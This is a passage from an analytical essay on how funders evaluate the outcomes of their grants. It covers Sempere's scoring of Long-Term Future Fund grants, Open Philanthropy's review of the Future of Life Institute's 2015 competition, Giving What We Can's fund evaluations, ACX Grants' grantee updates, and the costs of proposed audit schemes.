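A commenter asked Sempere whether "than expected" referred to the fund's expectations at the time of the grant, his own, or what one should expect from such donations in general. Sempere agreed that this was tricky. Ideally he would have measured the good done per dollar, but that was impractical across such different projects. Instead he asked whether each grant had achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

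Whether a grant achieved its purpose is a sensible question, but the names of the codes compare results with expectations. A project can achieve its purpose and only meet expectations, or achieve half of an ambitious purpose and exceed them. The scale also switches halfway down from "expected" to "hoped for". People usually hope for more than they expect, so a grant could be both as successful as expected and not as successful as hoped for.

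Many of the purposes were hard to test in any case. Some examples from the payout reports:

- Alex Turner received $30,000 for a thesis partly about limiting an AI system's side effects. The manager who recommended him doubted that this line of research would lead to much, and wrote that the grant endorsed Turner's way of working and not his research direction.
- Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. The manager mainly wanted to give her time to find the right role, and said that his brief look at her work wasn't the reason for the grant.
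- Three people received $30,000 each to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. The fund said that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of their work, but an outsider would not see such an assessment unless someone published it.
- The AI non-profit Ought received $10,000 partly so that the fund could show what kind of organisation it wanted to support. It achieved that as soon as it announced the grant.

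A search for papers would be a fair test of only some of these grants. Turner's is the most awkward case. If he had published an excellent paper on side effects, he would have done what he applied to do and exceeded the manager's expectations, but the manager might still have thought the paper did little for AI safety. Two careful evaluators could agree on all the facts and still code the grant differently.

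Excluding the unknowns, 6 grants did better than expected, 5 did as expected and 6 did worse. One commenter found the results encouraging for a different reason, taking this near-even split as a sign that the fund had judged its grantees' chances well. The split is weak evidence of that, because Sempere was by his own account assessing whether grants had met their purpose, not whether the fund had predicted their outcomes. He had no numerical predictions to compare the outcomes with, though forecasts recorded when a grant is made would supply them.

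Sempere was also the only person who assigned codes, and he published no written rules for them. If two evaluators had assigned codes separately, readers could see how often they agreed. Each grant makes up more than 4 percentage points of the rate among the 23, so disagreement over three of them would move it by 13 points. Sempere had only the fund's descriptions of the grants, not the applications, and he acknowledged that he lacked inside information.

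In the comments, Sempere added that individuals did better than organisations, though there were few organisations. He said that grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered, and that most of the individual researchers visibly did well. Those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he suspected that he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed. This kind of hindsight is very hard to avoid when one person reads the plan and scores the result in the same sitting.

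Sempere was least surprised that people with experience in the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. Someone else involved in the project, who had read the private evaluations, agreed and thought that regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of the results. That predictability is reassuring if the regulars know who is good. But people with a track record also tend to have websites, followers and old posts that link to their new ones, which makes their successes easier to find. A study based on quick searches would therefore make them look better even if they did no better than newcomers, and Sempere's table cannot separate the two explanations.

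### When a search finds nothing

At first, Sempere was inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. He changed his mind after following up on some of the grants, because several people who seemed to have produced nothing had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. He does not say how many grants he followed up or how many turned out this way, though those numbers would have helped readers guess what happened to the remaining six.

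The lack of an online trace is still some evidence that a grant failed, as a reply in a related discussion pointed out. Suppose that 60 of 100 grants succeed, and that a fifth of the successes and half of the failures leave no trace online. A search will then find nothing for 12 successful grants and 20 failed ones, so a grant with no trace has a 38% chance of having succeeded, compared with 60% overall. With these invented numbers, about two of Sempere's six unknowns would be successes, and the success rate among the 23 grants would be around 57%.

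How much a lack of public traces lowers the chance that a project succeeded depends on the kind of project. If someone was funded to make YouTube videos and no videos exist, the project almost certainly failed. But another grantee received $10,000 to study machine learning before a PhD, and that project may never have produced anything to put online. A commenter also noticed in 2019 that most of the people funded for independent AI safety research in the April and August rounds already had little or no online presence, so finding nothing about them online two years later is weak evidence that their projects failed.

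Another participant in the discussion sensibly distinguished judging one grantee from judging a whole round. If a promised book never appears, its author may have fallen ill or taken a better job, so an evaluator who has only run a quick search should write that the outcome is unclear. But if seven of ten grants in a round have no findable result, it is reasonable to conclude that the round went worse than it should have, even though nobody can say which of the seven failed.

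By that standard, Sempere handled the unknowns well in his table by giving them their own code. His "30 to 40%" figure is less careful if he got it by counting the unknowns as failures.

The 2018–2019 payout reports often quote the application and explain at length what the manager hoped for. The same method would work less well on grants made after EA Funds announced that grantees could opt out of public reports (*Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*).

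### Keeping the scores private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant he scored but kept the full document private. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He did not report whether the managers agreed with his codes, although they knew more about the grants than its other readers.

He considered five options, from publishing everything to publishing only the totals, and settled on the totals plus two examples, one about a fairly public figure and the other about someone whose permission he asked. He was mainly concerned for the grantees. Most had probably taken a reasonable risk, and a public verdict of failure could be painful and make others treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would hurt the person it was about far more than it would hurt him. Someone in the discussion added that people might stop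 applying for grants if they expected strangers to review them later. One of the fund's managers similarly expected to keep the results of any internal evaluation private, because they would show which grantees the fund thought had succeeded.

These are good reasons, particularly for individuals who received $20,000 or $30,000 early in their careers. But the drawback for readers is serious, because they have to trust 21 codes without seeing the evidence, and the study's author warns that he spent little time on each grant and might be wrong. Kocherga is the one example that outside information makes it possible to check, and its code depends on how one reads the application. Readers can't know whether the other 21 are more or less clear-cut.

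Publication also gives people a chance to correct mistakes. When Nicolae criticised the video game grant by name, its evaluator replied with facts that no web search would have found. Manifold's *Austin's Scores* goes further by publishing one judge's opinions of named projects in another grant round. He admits that one of the projects he rated most highly had first looked to him like a scam. Readers can therefore judge how far to trust his first impressions, which they can't do with Sempere's.

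The executive director of EA Funds welcomed Sempere's study and raised the idea of paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received more than 120 points in the forum's voting system, whatever its conclusions. This would be a good way to avoid rewarding flattery, but votes are a weak test of accuracy when voters cannot see the scores given to individual grants.

Several options fell between full publication and near-total privacy. Sempere thought that evaluators could generally judge organisations in public, and someone who replied to him said the same of any organisation that asks the public for money, which would include MIRI and CFAR. For individuals, one person suggested letting each grantee veto publication. If a grantee did so, the evaluator would say only whether the verdict was positive or negative. Others recommended sending drafts to grantees first, which catches factual errors but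 takes a lot of time. Removing names might not help much, since a description of the project would often identify the grantee.

Even the totals in Sempere's table reveal how he coded three of the 28 grants, because only those three had amounts that were not whole thousands of dollars: $4,500 for an informal AI safety conference, $26,250 for the biosecurity summit and $17,900 for a workshop on careers in AI governance. The rows that end in 500, 250 and 900 show that he coded the conference "more successful than expected" and the summit "as successful as expected", and found very little information about the workshop. This method doesn't reveal which grants he coded as failures, because many combinations of grants would add up to the totals in those rows. An evaluator who wants to keep the codes of a small portfolio secret should round the amounts.

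Asking the grantees was the simplest option. One 2019 grantee volunteered in the comments to have their evaluation published. Another commenter had assumed this grantee was among the five Sempere had not evaluated.

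## Reviews by people with inside access

Sempere could find very little about 6 of the 23 grants he scored. Someone with access to the funder's files can read the proposals and progress reports and find out which funded projects were nearly rejected. But such people have often helped choose the grants, or work closely with those who did.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition

In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. It funded 37 projects, with $1,186,000 of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the projects after a year and a half, about halfway through the three years that many of them were due to last.

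Most of the judgements came from Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel, who had both been involved in the competition. Dewey had helped the institute administer it, and later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact during the competition. For eight of the projects, the reviewers drew on first-year reports. They had not evaluated the projects in depth, and said they had low confidence in many of their judgements. The institute's staff also read the review before it was published.

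Open Philanthropy sorted many of the projects into groups:

| Group | Projects | Share of 37 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for field growth | 4 | 11% | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | 24% | Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened otherwise |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | 16% | Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them, and some might have happened anyway |
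| Effective altruism community | 8 | 22% | Similar work was somewhat likely with or without the competition |
| CFAR and SPARC, its summer programme | 2 | 5% | Likely to be valuable |
| No group | at least 8 | at least 22% | None published |

The named groups add up to at most 29 projects, and fewer if any project belongs to two groups, as a policy project run by someone in the effective altruism community might. At least eight projects therefore have no published verdict. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, so readers cannot tell which ones are missing or why. They may have been mediocre, or the reviewers may have had nothing to say about them. Sempere's table, by contrast, includes a row for unknowns.

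### Was it 35% or 75%?

The first two groups contain 13 projects, so 35% of the portfolio was strong by Open Philanthropy's own standards. One could also argue for counting only the nine projects in the second group, or 24%, because only those are described as probably having depended on the competition. Adding CFAR and SPARC, which Open Philanthropy later funded separately, to the 13 gives 15 projects, or 41%.

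Open Philanthropy also looked at the projects its own money had made possible. About eight of the 37 projects eventually funded had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these marginal projects (75%) had "gone fairly well" and two had made less progress than expected.

The 75% success rate for projects that nearly missed out is about twice the 35% for the whole portfolio, but the two figures measure different things. A project counted towards the 75% if it made decent progress in its first year. The 35% includes only projects that one particular funder would want to pay for, or that looked especially good for the field. A policy project could finish all its work on time and still not meet that standard. If the reviewers had counted every project that was going fairly well, the total might have been 28 or more of the 37. They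 do not say how many of the eight marginal projects were among the 13 strong ones, which is the figure that would connect the two results.

The 75% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only eight projects. A different outcome for one project would change it by 12.5 percentage points. Even if the eight had been a random sample from a much larger group, six successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 97%.

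It is also uncertain whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for those eight projects. The reviewers thought the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other projects' budgets. The competition had already lowered its average grant to fund more projects, which worried some applicants. Still, eight is about the right number, since Open Philanthropy puts the average budget of many of the projects at around $60,000 a year, and its contribution would have covered six or seven of them for three years.

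These eight projects are the most useful part of the review for a donor deciding whether to give more, because extra money pays for marginal grants. No outsider could have identified them from a list of winners.

### Papers, workshops and relabelled research

The institute reported that the competition had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. That averages 1.2 papers and 2.4 workshops per project, but a few laboratories could have produced most of them. The workshop total includes events that grantees only took part in, so giving a talk at someone else's workshop may count as much as organising one.

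Open Philanthropy used these totals only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. It thought its contribution had affected the totals relatively little, since the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

The reviewers had also become more worried about relabelled research, meaning projects that are nominally about AI safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. For example, a laboratory that has spent ten years on methods for proving software correct could add a paragraph about AI safety to its next proposal, win a grant and publish three good papers. Those papers would count towards the total of 43, and the first-year report would truthfully describe good progress, but the grant's counterfactual impact could still be close to zero.

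Open Philanthropy gives no examples of this and doesn't estimate how common it was. An insider could compare each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers and existing grants. An outsider could do much of this comparison too, because academic publications are public and anyone can check whether a laboratory's topics changed after 2015. Inside access matters less for this problem than time and some knowledge of the subject.

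A review based on first-year reports also comes too early to show whether a grant will change what a researcher works on. Open Philanthropy thought one benefit of the competition was that it prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to think about what they could do on safety. Such a researcher's first safety grant will probably pay for something close to their existing work. By the third year, they may have moved on to a problem they would never otherwise have worked on, or they may have returned to their earlier work.

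A count of project outcomes would miss some of the possible benefits. The US National Science Foundation, a large public funder of research, issued a call for proposals with language similar to the institute's after the computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed for it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy thought the competition might have contributed to both. If it contributed to either, that could matter more than all 43 papers. But Open Philanthropy's evidence was thin. The National Science Foundation official had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter from the institute, and the reviewers had no specific evidence of a link to the DARPA programme.

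### Marking one's own work

Lempel helped to design the final budgets for a number of grants, and the reviewers thought that about ten projects would probably have lost some value without his help. He concluded that taking part was worth the money, but was less confident that it was worth the considerable time he had spent. His answer is candid and only someone involved could have given it, but he was assessing his own work.

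The reviewers' case for Dario Amodei's contribution is weaker. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers and sat on the competition's review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and 10 did. Four of those won grants, the panel rejected another four, and Open Philanthropy's notes were unclear about the other two. The reviewers took the four grants as a sign that his presence had probably helped, but a grant only shows that the panel liked the proposal. The four projects had been running for 18 months by the time of the review, and the reviewers do not say how they had turned out.

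The decision not to name projects was meant to protect researchers from unfair reputational damage, much like Sempere's decision to keep his scores private. In practice, it mainly protected the disappointing projects. The two marginal projects that had made less progress than expected remain anonymous, but the reviewers named CFAR and SPARC and singled out a workshop by Jacob Steinhardt at a large machine learning conference as good for the field. They disclosed that Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

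The wording is gentle throughout, and "somewhat" appears nine times in a fairly short document. The hedging may honestly reflect how little the reviewers had checked. But Open Philanthropy had worked closely with the institute, which read the text before publication, so a reader cannot tell whether a given hedge reflects weak evidence or politeness.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation of LTFF

Giving What We Can (GWWC) encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and it needed to know which funds to recommend. In November 2023 it published its first evaluations of charity evaluators and grantmakers, including LTFF. GWWC said that nobody had independently evaluated such organisations' work before, but Sempere had already done so.

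According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room to use more money. GWWC knew of no clearly better option for donors in the field. It recommended LTFF as a top-rated fund and decided to split the budget of its new Risks and Resilience Fund equally between LTFF and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which also advises large donors.

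GWWC also found two weaknesses. It wanted LTFF to keep more, better and more varied records of why it made grants, and to answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to the very large number of applications. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair of the fund, reports that LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million.

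Poor records limit how far inside access can settle the questions Sempere had to leave open. If a manager never wrote down what the fund expected from a grant, an insider has to guess too, or ask the manager years later, when the manager already knows how the grant turned out.

GWWC's summary gives no success rate for LTFF's past grants, and its researchers had little time to calculate one. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning, discussion and correspondence. If all ten days had gone to the 263 grants made in the year to March 2023, that would have been about 18 minutes per grant. One commenter on the results pointed out that LTFF publicly explained its reasons for only a tiny minority of its grants and published almost no follow-up evaluations.

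GWWC admitted that in its work on LTFF it had conflicts of interest, little direct expertise in the field and limited access to information, partly because LTFF was not set up for this kind of evaluation.

"Top-rated" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because it depends on the alternatives. Researchers at Giving What We Can (GWWC) said in an online Q&A that an evaluator's recommendations might be the best available even if its work had not particularly impressed them. Besides LTFF, they had evaluated only one fund in the field, Longview's. One reader later said that GWWC's publicity had given the impression that LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell, although the report itself was much more tentative. The report's author replied that GWWC aims to recommend whatever has the highest expected impact given a donor's worldview, which may not be the most thoroughly vetted option.

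### What an evaluator can learn from the files

According to GWWC's *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), Longview let Townsend see at least some private information on every grant the fund had made. For several grants he could read almost the entire case. For the others he saw what Longview had told its donors, which generally left out some considerations. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations.

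Inside access let Townsend compare forecasts that Longview had made about one grantee several years earlier with public information, which Sempere could not do. The grantee had done at least as well as the forecasts implied. However, Longview told him that it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant. Since funders are less likely to renew disappointing grants, Longview's own checks will probably miss many of its worst forecasts.

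Access helped Townsend less with a grant in a technical field he did not know well. He found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but he had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. He also saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so he learned little about how it rejects projects. More generally, if a funder chooses which files to share, the evaluator may get more detail, but only about successful grants.

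In almost every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning, Longview had considered possible downsides or arguments against the grant. GWWC itself had left these out of the public reports it wrote for the fund. He thought LTFF was more even-handed in what it published, though it published less. Someone scoring Longview's fund from public reports alone would have missed most of the doubts its grantmakers had recorded.

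### GWWC's conflicts of interest

GWWC had awkward ties to both funds. It had started Longview's fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and stopped managing the fund's communications only partway through the evaluation. According to Townsend, GWWC and Longview were also projects of Effective Ventures, a legal umbrella for effective altruism organisations. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* notes that EA Funds, which includes LTFF, was one too.

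In 2023, GWWC evaluated three funds from this group and recommended them all (the third was EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund). Its one clearly unfavourable verdict was on an outside organisation, Animal Charity Evaluators. These are far too few cases to show bias, and GWWC has said that it gains nothing from recommending other members of the group. One commenter had expected GWWC to approve the funds without real scrutiny, but was won over by how critical the evaluations were.

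Animal Charity Evaluators replied at length in the comments under Giving What We Can's results. It accepted some of the criticism and disputed other parts, such as how easy it would be to estimate what an extra dollar achieves at a particular charity. This seems better than the 2017 arrangement because readers can see what the organisation disagreed with, whereas they can't see what the Future of Life Institute thought of Open Philanthropy's draft or whether anything changed because of it.

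### The second evaluation of LTFF

Giving What We Can's *GWWC’s 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed LTFF among the research team's next priorities for re-evaluation. LTFF closed in August 2026, apparently before the re-evaluation took place. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page about the successor fund, cites only the 2023 evaluation.

Evaluators have to wait until funders are ready. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the team approached eight potential candidates for evaluation in 2026, and only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was available and ready. The 2023 verdicts still apply, so donations that reach the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 will go to LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are winding down with a final round of grants. Those verdicts, based on about ten days of work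 on each fund, have guided nearly three years of donations.

EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, most likely in early 2027. GWWC will not carry over its verdict on LTFF to the new fund, but it considers the seed grant from LTFF's managers a positive signal, because they could have granted that money themselves. The grant is some evidence that people who know the field have confidence in the new fund, though LTFF's former head is hardly a neutral judge, since he will also advise it.

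The evaluators may at least have better material. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the new fund that will assess impact and include private grants in the totals. The first is due before the end of 2026. If, before paying each grant, the managers also write down what they expect it to achieve, GWWC will be able to compare results with those expectations, even for private grants.

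## Reports from the grantees themselves

Sempere learned how Kocherga, the Moscow venue, was doing by asking its organiser. A funder can do the same for every grant it has made. Grantees usually know better than anyone what happened to the money, but they have reasons to make the results sound good, and some never reply.

### 73 grants, 42 replies

ACX Grants is a small programme run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (Alexander, 2025) covers 73 numbered grants from two rounds, announced in late 2021 and early 2024, which cost about $3 million in total. Most paid for science, global health, animal welfare or political campaigns, and only seven were for AI safety. Alexander asked the grantees for updates and printed their replies with his own comments. *Manifund Q1 Retro*, a review by the platform that handled the second round's payments,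 also counts 33 projects in that round, worth $1.35 million, so the list for those years seems complete.

Give or take a few entries, the replies break down like this:

| | First round | Second round | Both | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee's own update | 19 | 23 | 42 (58%) | 1 |
| No update | 14 | 4 | 18 (25%) | 3 |
| Only Alexander's summary | 4 | 3 | 7 (10%) | 3 |
| Private, or awaiting permission | 2 | 2 | 4 (5%) | 0 |
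| Money returned | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 73 | 7 |

Many grantees told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder, so some of the missing replies were accidental. The first round has no update for 35% of its entries, compared with 12% for the second. This is unfortunate because three years after a grant is a better time to ask what a project achieved than one year after. For four of the first-round grantees who didn't reply, Alexander uses updates he had collected in 2022.

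Only one of the seven AI safety entries clearly contains the grantee's own account, the one for Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy organisation. But Alexander found something to report for all seven. One anonymous grantee, who received help to interview for a professorship, got the job and now leads AI safety research at a university. Luca De Leo, whom the programme helped get started in the field, runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. The Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalists had finished its first class of seven, but Alexander could not find its Voices programme.

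A generous evaluator could therefore record a discernible result for all seven AI safety grants. A stricter one would ask how much De Leo's grant contributed to his later career, and might count the two grants to Good Ancestors and its earlier incarnation as one.

Two other grants had a different purpose but led to AI safety work. A team that had planned to check the designs of clinical trials switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and a political candidate who lost now works at an AI policy think tank. An evaluator who searched the list for AI safety grants would miss both.

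### Did the Seattle grant succeed?

Alexander assigns no outcome codes. He gives no explicit reason, but his comments on a voting reform grant show how hard assigning them would have been. The grantee wanted Seattle's primaries to use approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The proposal qualified for the November 2022 ballot. The city council then added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, in which people rank the candidates, and three council members said they hoped neither would pass. Voters narrowly approved instant-runoff voting, which Seattle will use in 2027.

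The grantee found it hard to guess whether the new system would be better than the old one, or even what to measure. Alexander asks whether this counts as a success for the grant but doesn't answer. On Sempere's scale, one evaluator could choose "not successful" because the proposal lost, while another could choose "as successful as expected" because Seattle changed how it votes.

By the end of the post, Alexander lists "Passed an instant runoff vote proposition in Seattle" among the things that grantees have already accomplished, although the grantee had campaigned for something else.

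Alexander is generous with other results too. A fish welfare group in Turkey reported that several companies had signed commitments on how many fish they keep together and how they slaughter them. In his list, Alexander credits grantees with improving the conditions of 30 million fish. The evidence in the update is mostly the companies' own statements, though they may well be keeping their commitments.

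The largest claim is about Good Ancestors' work on AI safety. The group reported that it was the only non-profit to give oral evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry, and that it had engaged the government on several AI issues. Alexander also credits it with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, which its own update doesn't mention. He may have had other information, but readers can't check the claim from what he published. He thinks the group's achievements go a substantial way towards repaying the cost of all 73 grants, but he is wary of his own enthusiasm because lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians at making people feel heard.

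### From startup valuations to charity

Alexander also tries to put a price on the whole programme:

- The startups that came out of ACX Grants are worth about $50 million.
- Investors who fund a company at the earliest stage usually get about 5% of it. If ACX Grants had been such an investor, its shares would be worth $2.5 million.
- About a fifth of the grants went to projects that were trying to become valuable companies. If the other four-fifths did about as well, they are "worth" $10 million.

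That makes $12.5 million for a programme that cost $3 million. Alexander calls this a sanity check and not a real number.

The inputs to his estimate are unreliable. He puts Manifold at $22 million, Highway Pharmaceuticals at $5 million, and Valuebase, which estimates land values, in the "mid 9 digits", or hundreds of millions of dollars. The Valuebase figure must be wrong, because he also says that the three companies total $50–100 million and that Manifold is worth the most. Elsewhere he puts Valuebase at $14 million, which brings the total to $41 million and lowers the final estimate to about $10 million, so the error makes little difference.

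The last step is much weaker because it assumes that the charitable grants "did about as well", which is what the review was meant to test. The startup figure comes from about 15 grants, only three of which are known to have produced a company worth more than a million dollars. Alexander himself says the estimate may be too high, because one outlier supplied much of the value, or too low, because most of the programme did not aim for market value.

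The 5% doesn't transfer well to charities either. It is the share of a company that founders typically give up for early money, and work on safer births or better AI policy has no shares to sell. ACX Grants deserves almost none of the credit for a charity's work if the charity would have found the money elsewhere, but it may deserve nearly all of it if nobody else would have paid.

The estimate treats a dollar of company shares as equal to a dollar's worth of charitable good. On that assumption, with $2.5 million from the startups, the charitable grants would need to be worth only $500,000, a twentieth of what Alexander assumes, for the programme to recover its cost. But the calculation doesn't measure charitable good, so it provides almost no evidence about the AI safety grants.

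### Who stays silent, and what the others write

Grantees who don't reply have not necessarily failed. Of the 18 grantees who didn't reply to Alexander, about nine had visible signs of continuing or completed work. Six had stalled, shrunk or left no findable result, and he had no recent information on the other three.

Some of the grantees who sent no update are active, including Valuebase, where the request for an update got lost, and the Good Science Project, which Alexander credits with influencing Congress on research funding. He could find nothing about two others, a primer on political change and a campaign to repeal an agreement on runaway children. Dropping the silent grantees would therefore remove some of the best results and some of the worst. Unless someone investigates these grantees, the success rate can only be given as a range, as with Sempere's unknown grants.

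Grantees who do reply have a reason to sound successful. Alexander was considering a third round when he asked for updates, and some first-round grantees had already received money again in the second. Thousands of potential donors may also read the updates, and at least four updates ask readers for money or for introductions to funders.

Even so, many grantees were surprisingly frank. In at least six of the 42 updates, grantees reported that their original plan had failed or that they had dropped it. A researcher who had hoped to influence the World Health Organization's choice of flu vaccine strains concluded, after attending its meetings, that this was not feasible. The person who maintains a search engine for forecasts said that its new dashboards hadn't become popular, and recommended a rival. But none of the six concluded that the grant had been a waste. Members of a team working on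 a genetic therapy against suffering had to abandon their initial plans but still judged the grant "worth it".

A problem that is harder to fix is that grantees often don't know what their work changed, so they report what they produced. One grant paid for a survey about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The survey found broad support for such trials, and a journal published it. Alexander liked the paper but couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind or lead to more trials.

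Some projects try to estimate their effects. More than 11,000 health workers in Nigeria had completed one grantee's online course in newborn care, and an evaluation found that birth attendants gave better care afterwards. The grantee then used a model to estimate that the programme was 24 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, though a sceptic might distrust the model. The AI safety entries mostly list only testimony, a workshop, a class of fellows or a new job.

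Reports also favour people who write well. Alexander noticed that applicants who communicated well usually turned out to be good bets, and admitted that this was a self-serving conclusion for a blogger. He may be right, but good writers also write better updates, so a funder who relies on updates would probably reach the same conclusion even if good writers' projects were no better than anyone else's.

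### The Long-Term Future Fund's unpublished reports

LTFF collected similar reports but did not publish them. In the 2024 discussion of Nicolae's post about the missing video game, someone answering for the fund said that grantees submitted a progress report every six months. The fund used these reports when the same people applied again. It had also tried office hours, which some grantees used to discuss their progress.

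The fund's grant agreements often allowed it to reclaim money if progress was unsatisfactory. The staff member was nervous about doing so unless both sides had agreed in advance on what satisfactory meant. Even a rarely used clause gives a struggling grantee some reason to write a cheerful report. But the staff member also said that grantees who felt they had underperformed often offered to return money.

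Bad news in the progress reports did influence the fund. The staff member had become less keen on speculative advocacy grants, partly because the reports showed that they rarely worked out, though the fund had not made many. Donors would have found this useful, but they learned of it only because a critic had picked out a bad grant.

The managers had wanted to do more for years. In 2019, one of them told a donor that proper follow-up would take more time than the managers had, and suggested they might hire someone half-time to help. Meanwhile, the manager planned to look closely at past grants when grantees reapplied, because many probably would and having a real decision to make would encourage a more careful review.

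That was a sensible way to ration time, but people whose projects collapsed or who left the field are less likely to apply again, so the fund would learn least about some of its worst grants. It would also miss people who did so well that they no longer needed a small fund.

By June 2024, LTFF had commissioned some evaluation work and was unhappy with the results. The staff member who described the progress reports suspected that finding something better should be a priority for the second half of the year. They listed areas to cover, including technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and communications. Another person at the fund wrote that better public retrospectives would be among their top projects if they had more time.

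No such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed in August 2026. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes grants that LTFF narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors what extra money would buy. The fund fictionalised these grants to protect applicants, so nobody can look up what became of them. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argues for the fund by pointing to gaps it filled, such as small grants and projects too unusual for other funders.

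The Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement does not promise a review of outcomes either. For years, the fund had prioritized making grants over following up on them. Its author explains that he and other managers then found work that felt more valuable than grantmaking.

The progress reports could still be useful if EA Funds has kept them. Assigning an outcome code to each of LTFF's roughly 820 grants would take about 205 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, at 15 minutes per grant. The codes would rely on grantees' own accounts, and early grants may have no reports, but they would cover far more of the portfolio than Sempere could.

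### What Manifund makes public

Manifund's regranting page includes many of the regrantors' reasons for their grants, which is more than most funders do, but it has no field for results. For example, it explains that Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, because it seemed to have done hands-on outreach very well. It doesn't describe what Apart did with the money.

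Grantees can post reports on Manifund's project pages. The Turkish fish welfare group posted a longer version of its update there, with caveats that the short version left out. But the regranting page doesn't show how many of its 201 projects have reported anything, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it. Manifund has also experimented with impact certificates, which let investors fund charitable projects in the hope of being repaid if the projects succeed. Founders posted updates infrequently in those experiments, and investors and funders did no better.

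Manifund again uses selected successes to sum up its record. *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post, argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program" because giving is hits-based. Its example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that got its first funding, about $143,000, from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant, which the post describes as Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety.

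This is an impressive result for a small grant, but Timaeus is one of 201 projects and received less than 3% of the $5.1 million that regrantors have given away. Another funder decided to spend the $160 million, which shows confidence in the group but not yet a benefit to the world. Jesse lists the same grant among three "awesome" ones in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* and credits it with speeding up the research by months. This more modest claim is probably a better estimate of the grant's counterfactual impact.

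### A short form with random audits

One commenter under Nicolae's post suggested a cheap way to cover every grant. The fund would automatically email grantees a form that showed what they had written in their applications and asked how well they had achieved it. Someone would then check a random sample of the answers to give everyone a reason to be honest.

Showing grantees their original promises is a good idea because it makes the project harder to redefine later. Asking everyone the same questions would also make the answers easier to compare than Alexander's free-form updates. Another commenter doubted that the incentives could ever be good enough to make self-assessments trustworthy, and preferred outside evaluations, even brief ones that only noted whether there was evidence that a project had happened. The audits could include that check.

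An audit of the replies would still miss the people who didn't reply, so the evaluator should investigate them separately. LTFF funded 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. If a quarter of the grantees had ignored the form, as in Alexander's survey, about 247 would have replied and 80 would not. If the evaluator audited 25 replies at random and a tenth of all the replies were misleading, the audit would have a 94% chance of catching at least one. Each grantee who replied would have only a one-in-ten chance of being audited, so the audit would deter misleading replies only if the consequences were serious, such as losing the chance of another grant.

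One person in the discussion considered 2% to 8% of the grant money reasonable for evaluation, but warned that funders might not love it. The commenter who had proposed 2% thought $60,000 would pay a very competent person for four to six months. At that rate, and with 21 working days in a month, these budgets would have bought the following for the $12.16 million that LTFF paid out in those 16 months:

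| | 2% of the money | 8% of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $243,000 | $973,000 |
| Budget per grant | $744 | $2,975 |
| Working days per grant | 1.0–1.6 | 4.2–6.2 |

Even the smaller budget is generous compared with Giving What We Can's roughly ten researcher-days per organisation. A day is enough time to read a progress report, look for the promised product and email the grantee, but not to judge whether a technical paper was good.

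The form would cost much less. If it took 15 minutes to read each reply, two days to audit each of the 25 sampled grants and one day to investigate each grantee who didn't reply, the work would take about 138 days. It would cost between $66,000 and $98,000, which is less than 1% of the grant money. These times are guesses, but even if they doubled, the total would stay within the 2% budget.

If the estimate is right, at least $145,000 of the 2% budget would be left. A form can't establish a grant's effects, so this money could pay specialists to look for them among the largest grants and a random sample of the rest.

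## Baselines: forecasts made in advance and applicants who were refused

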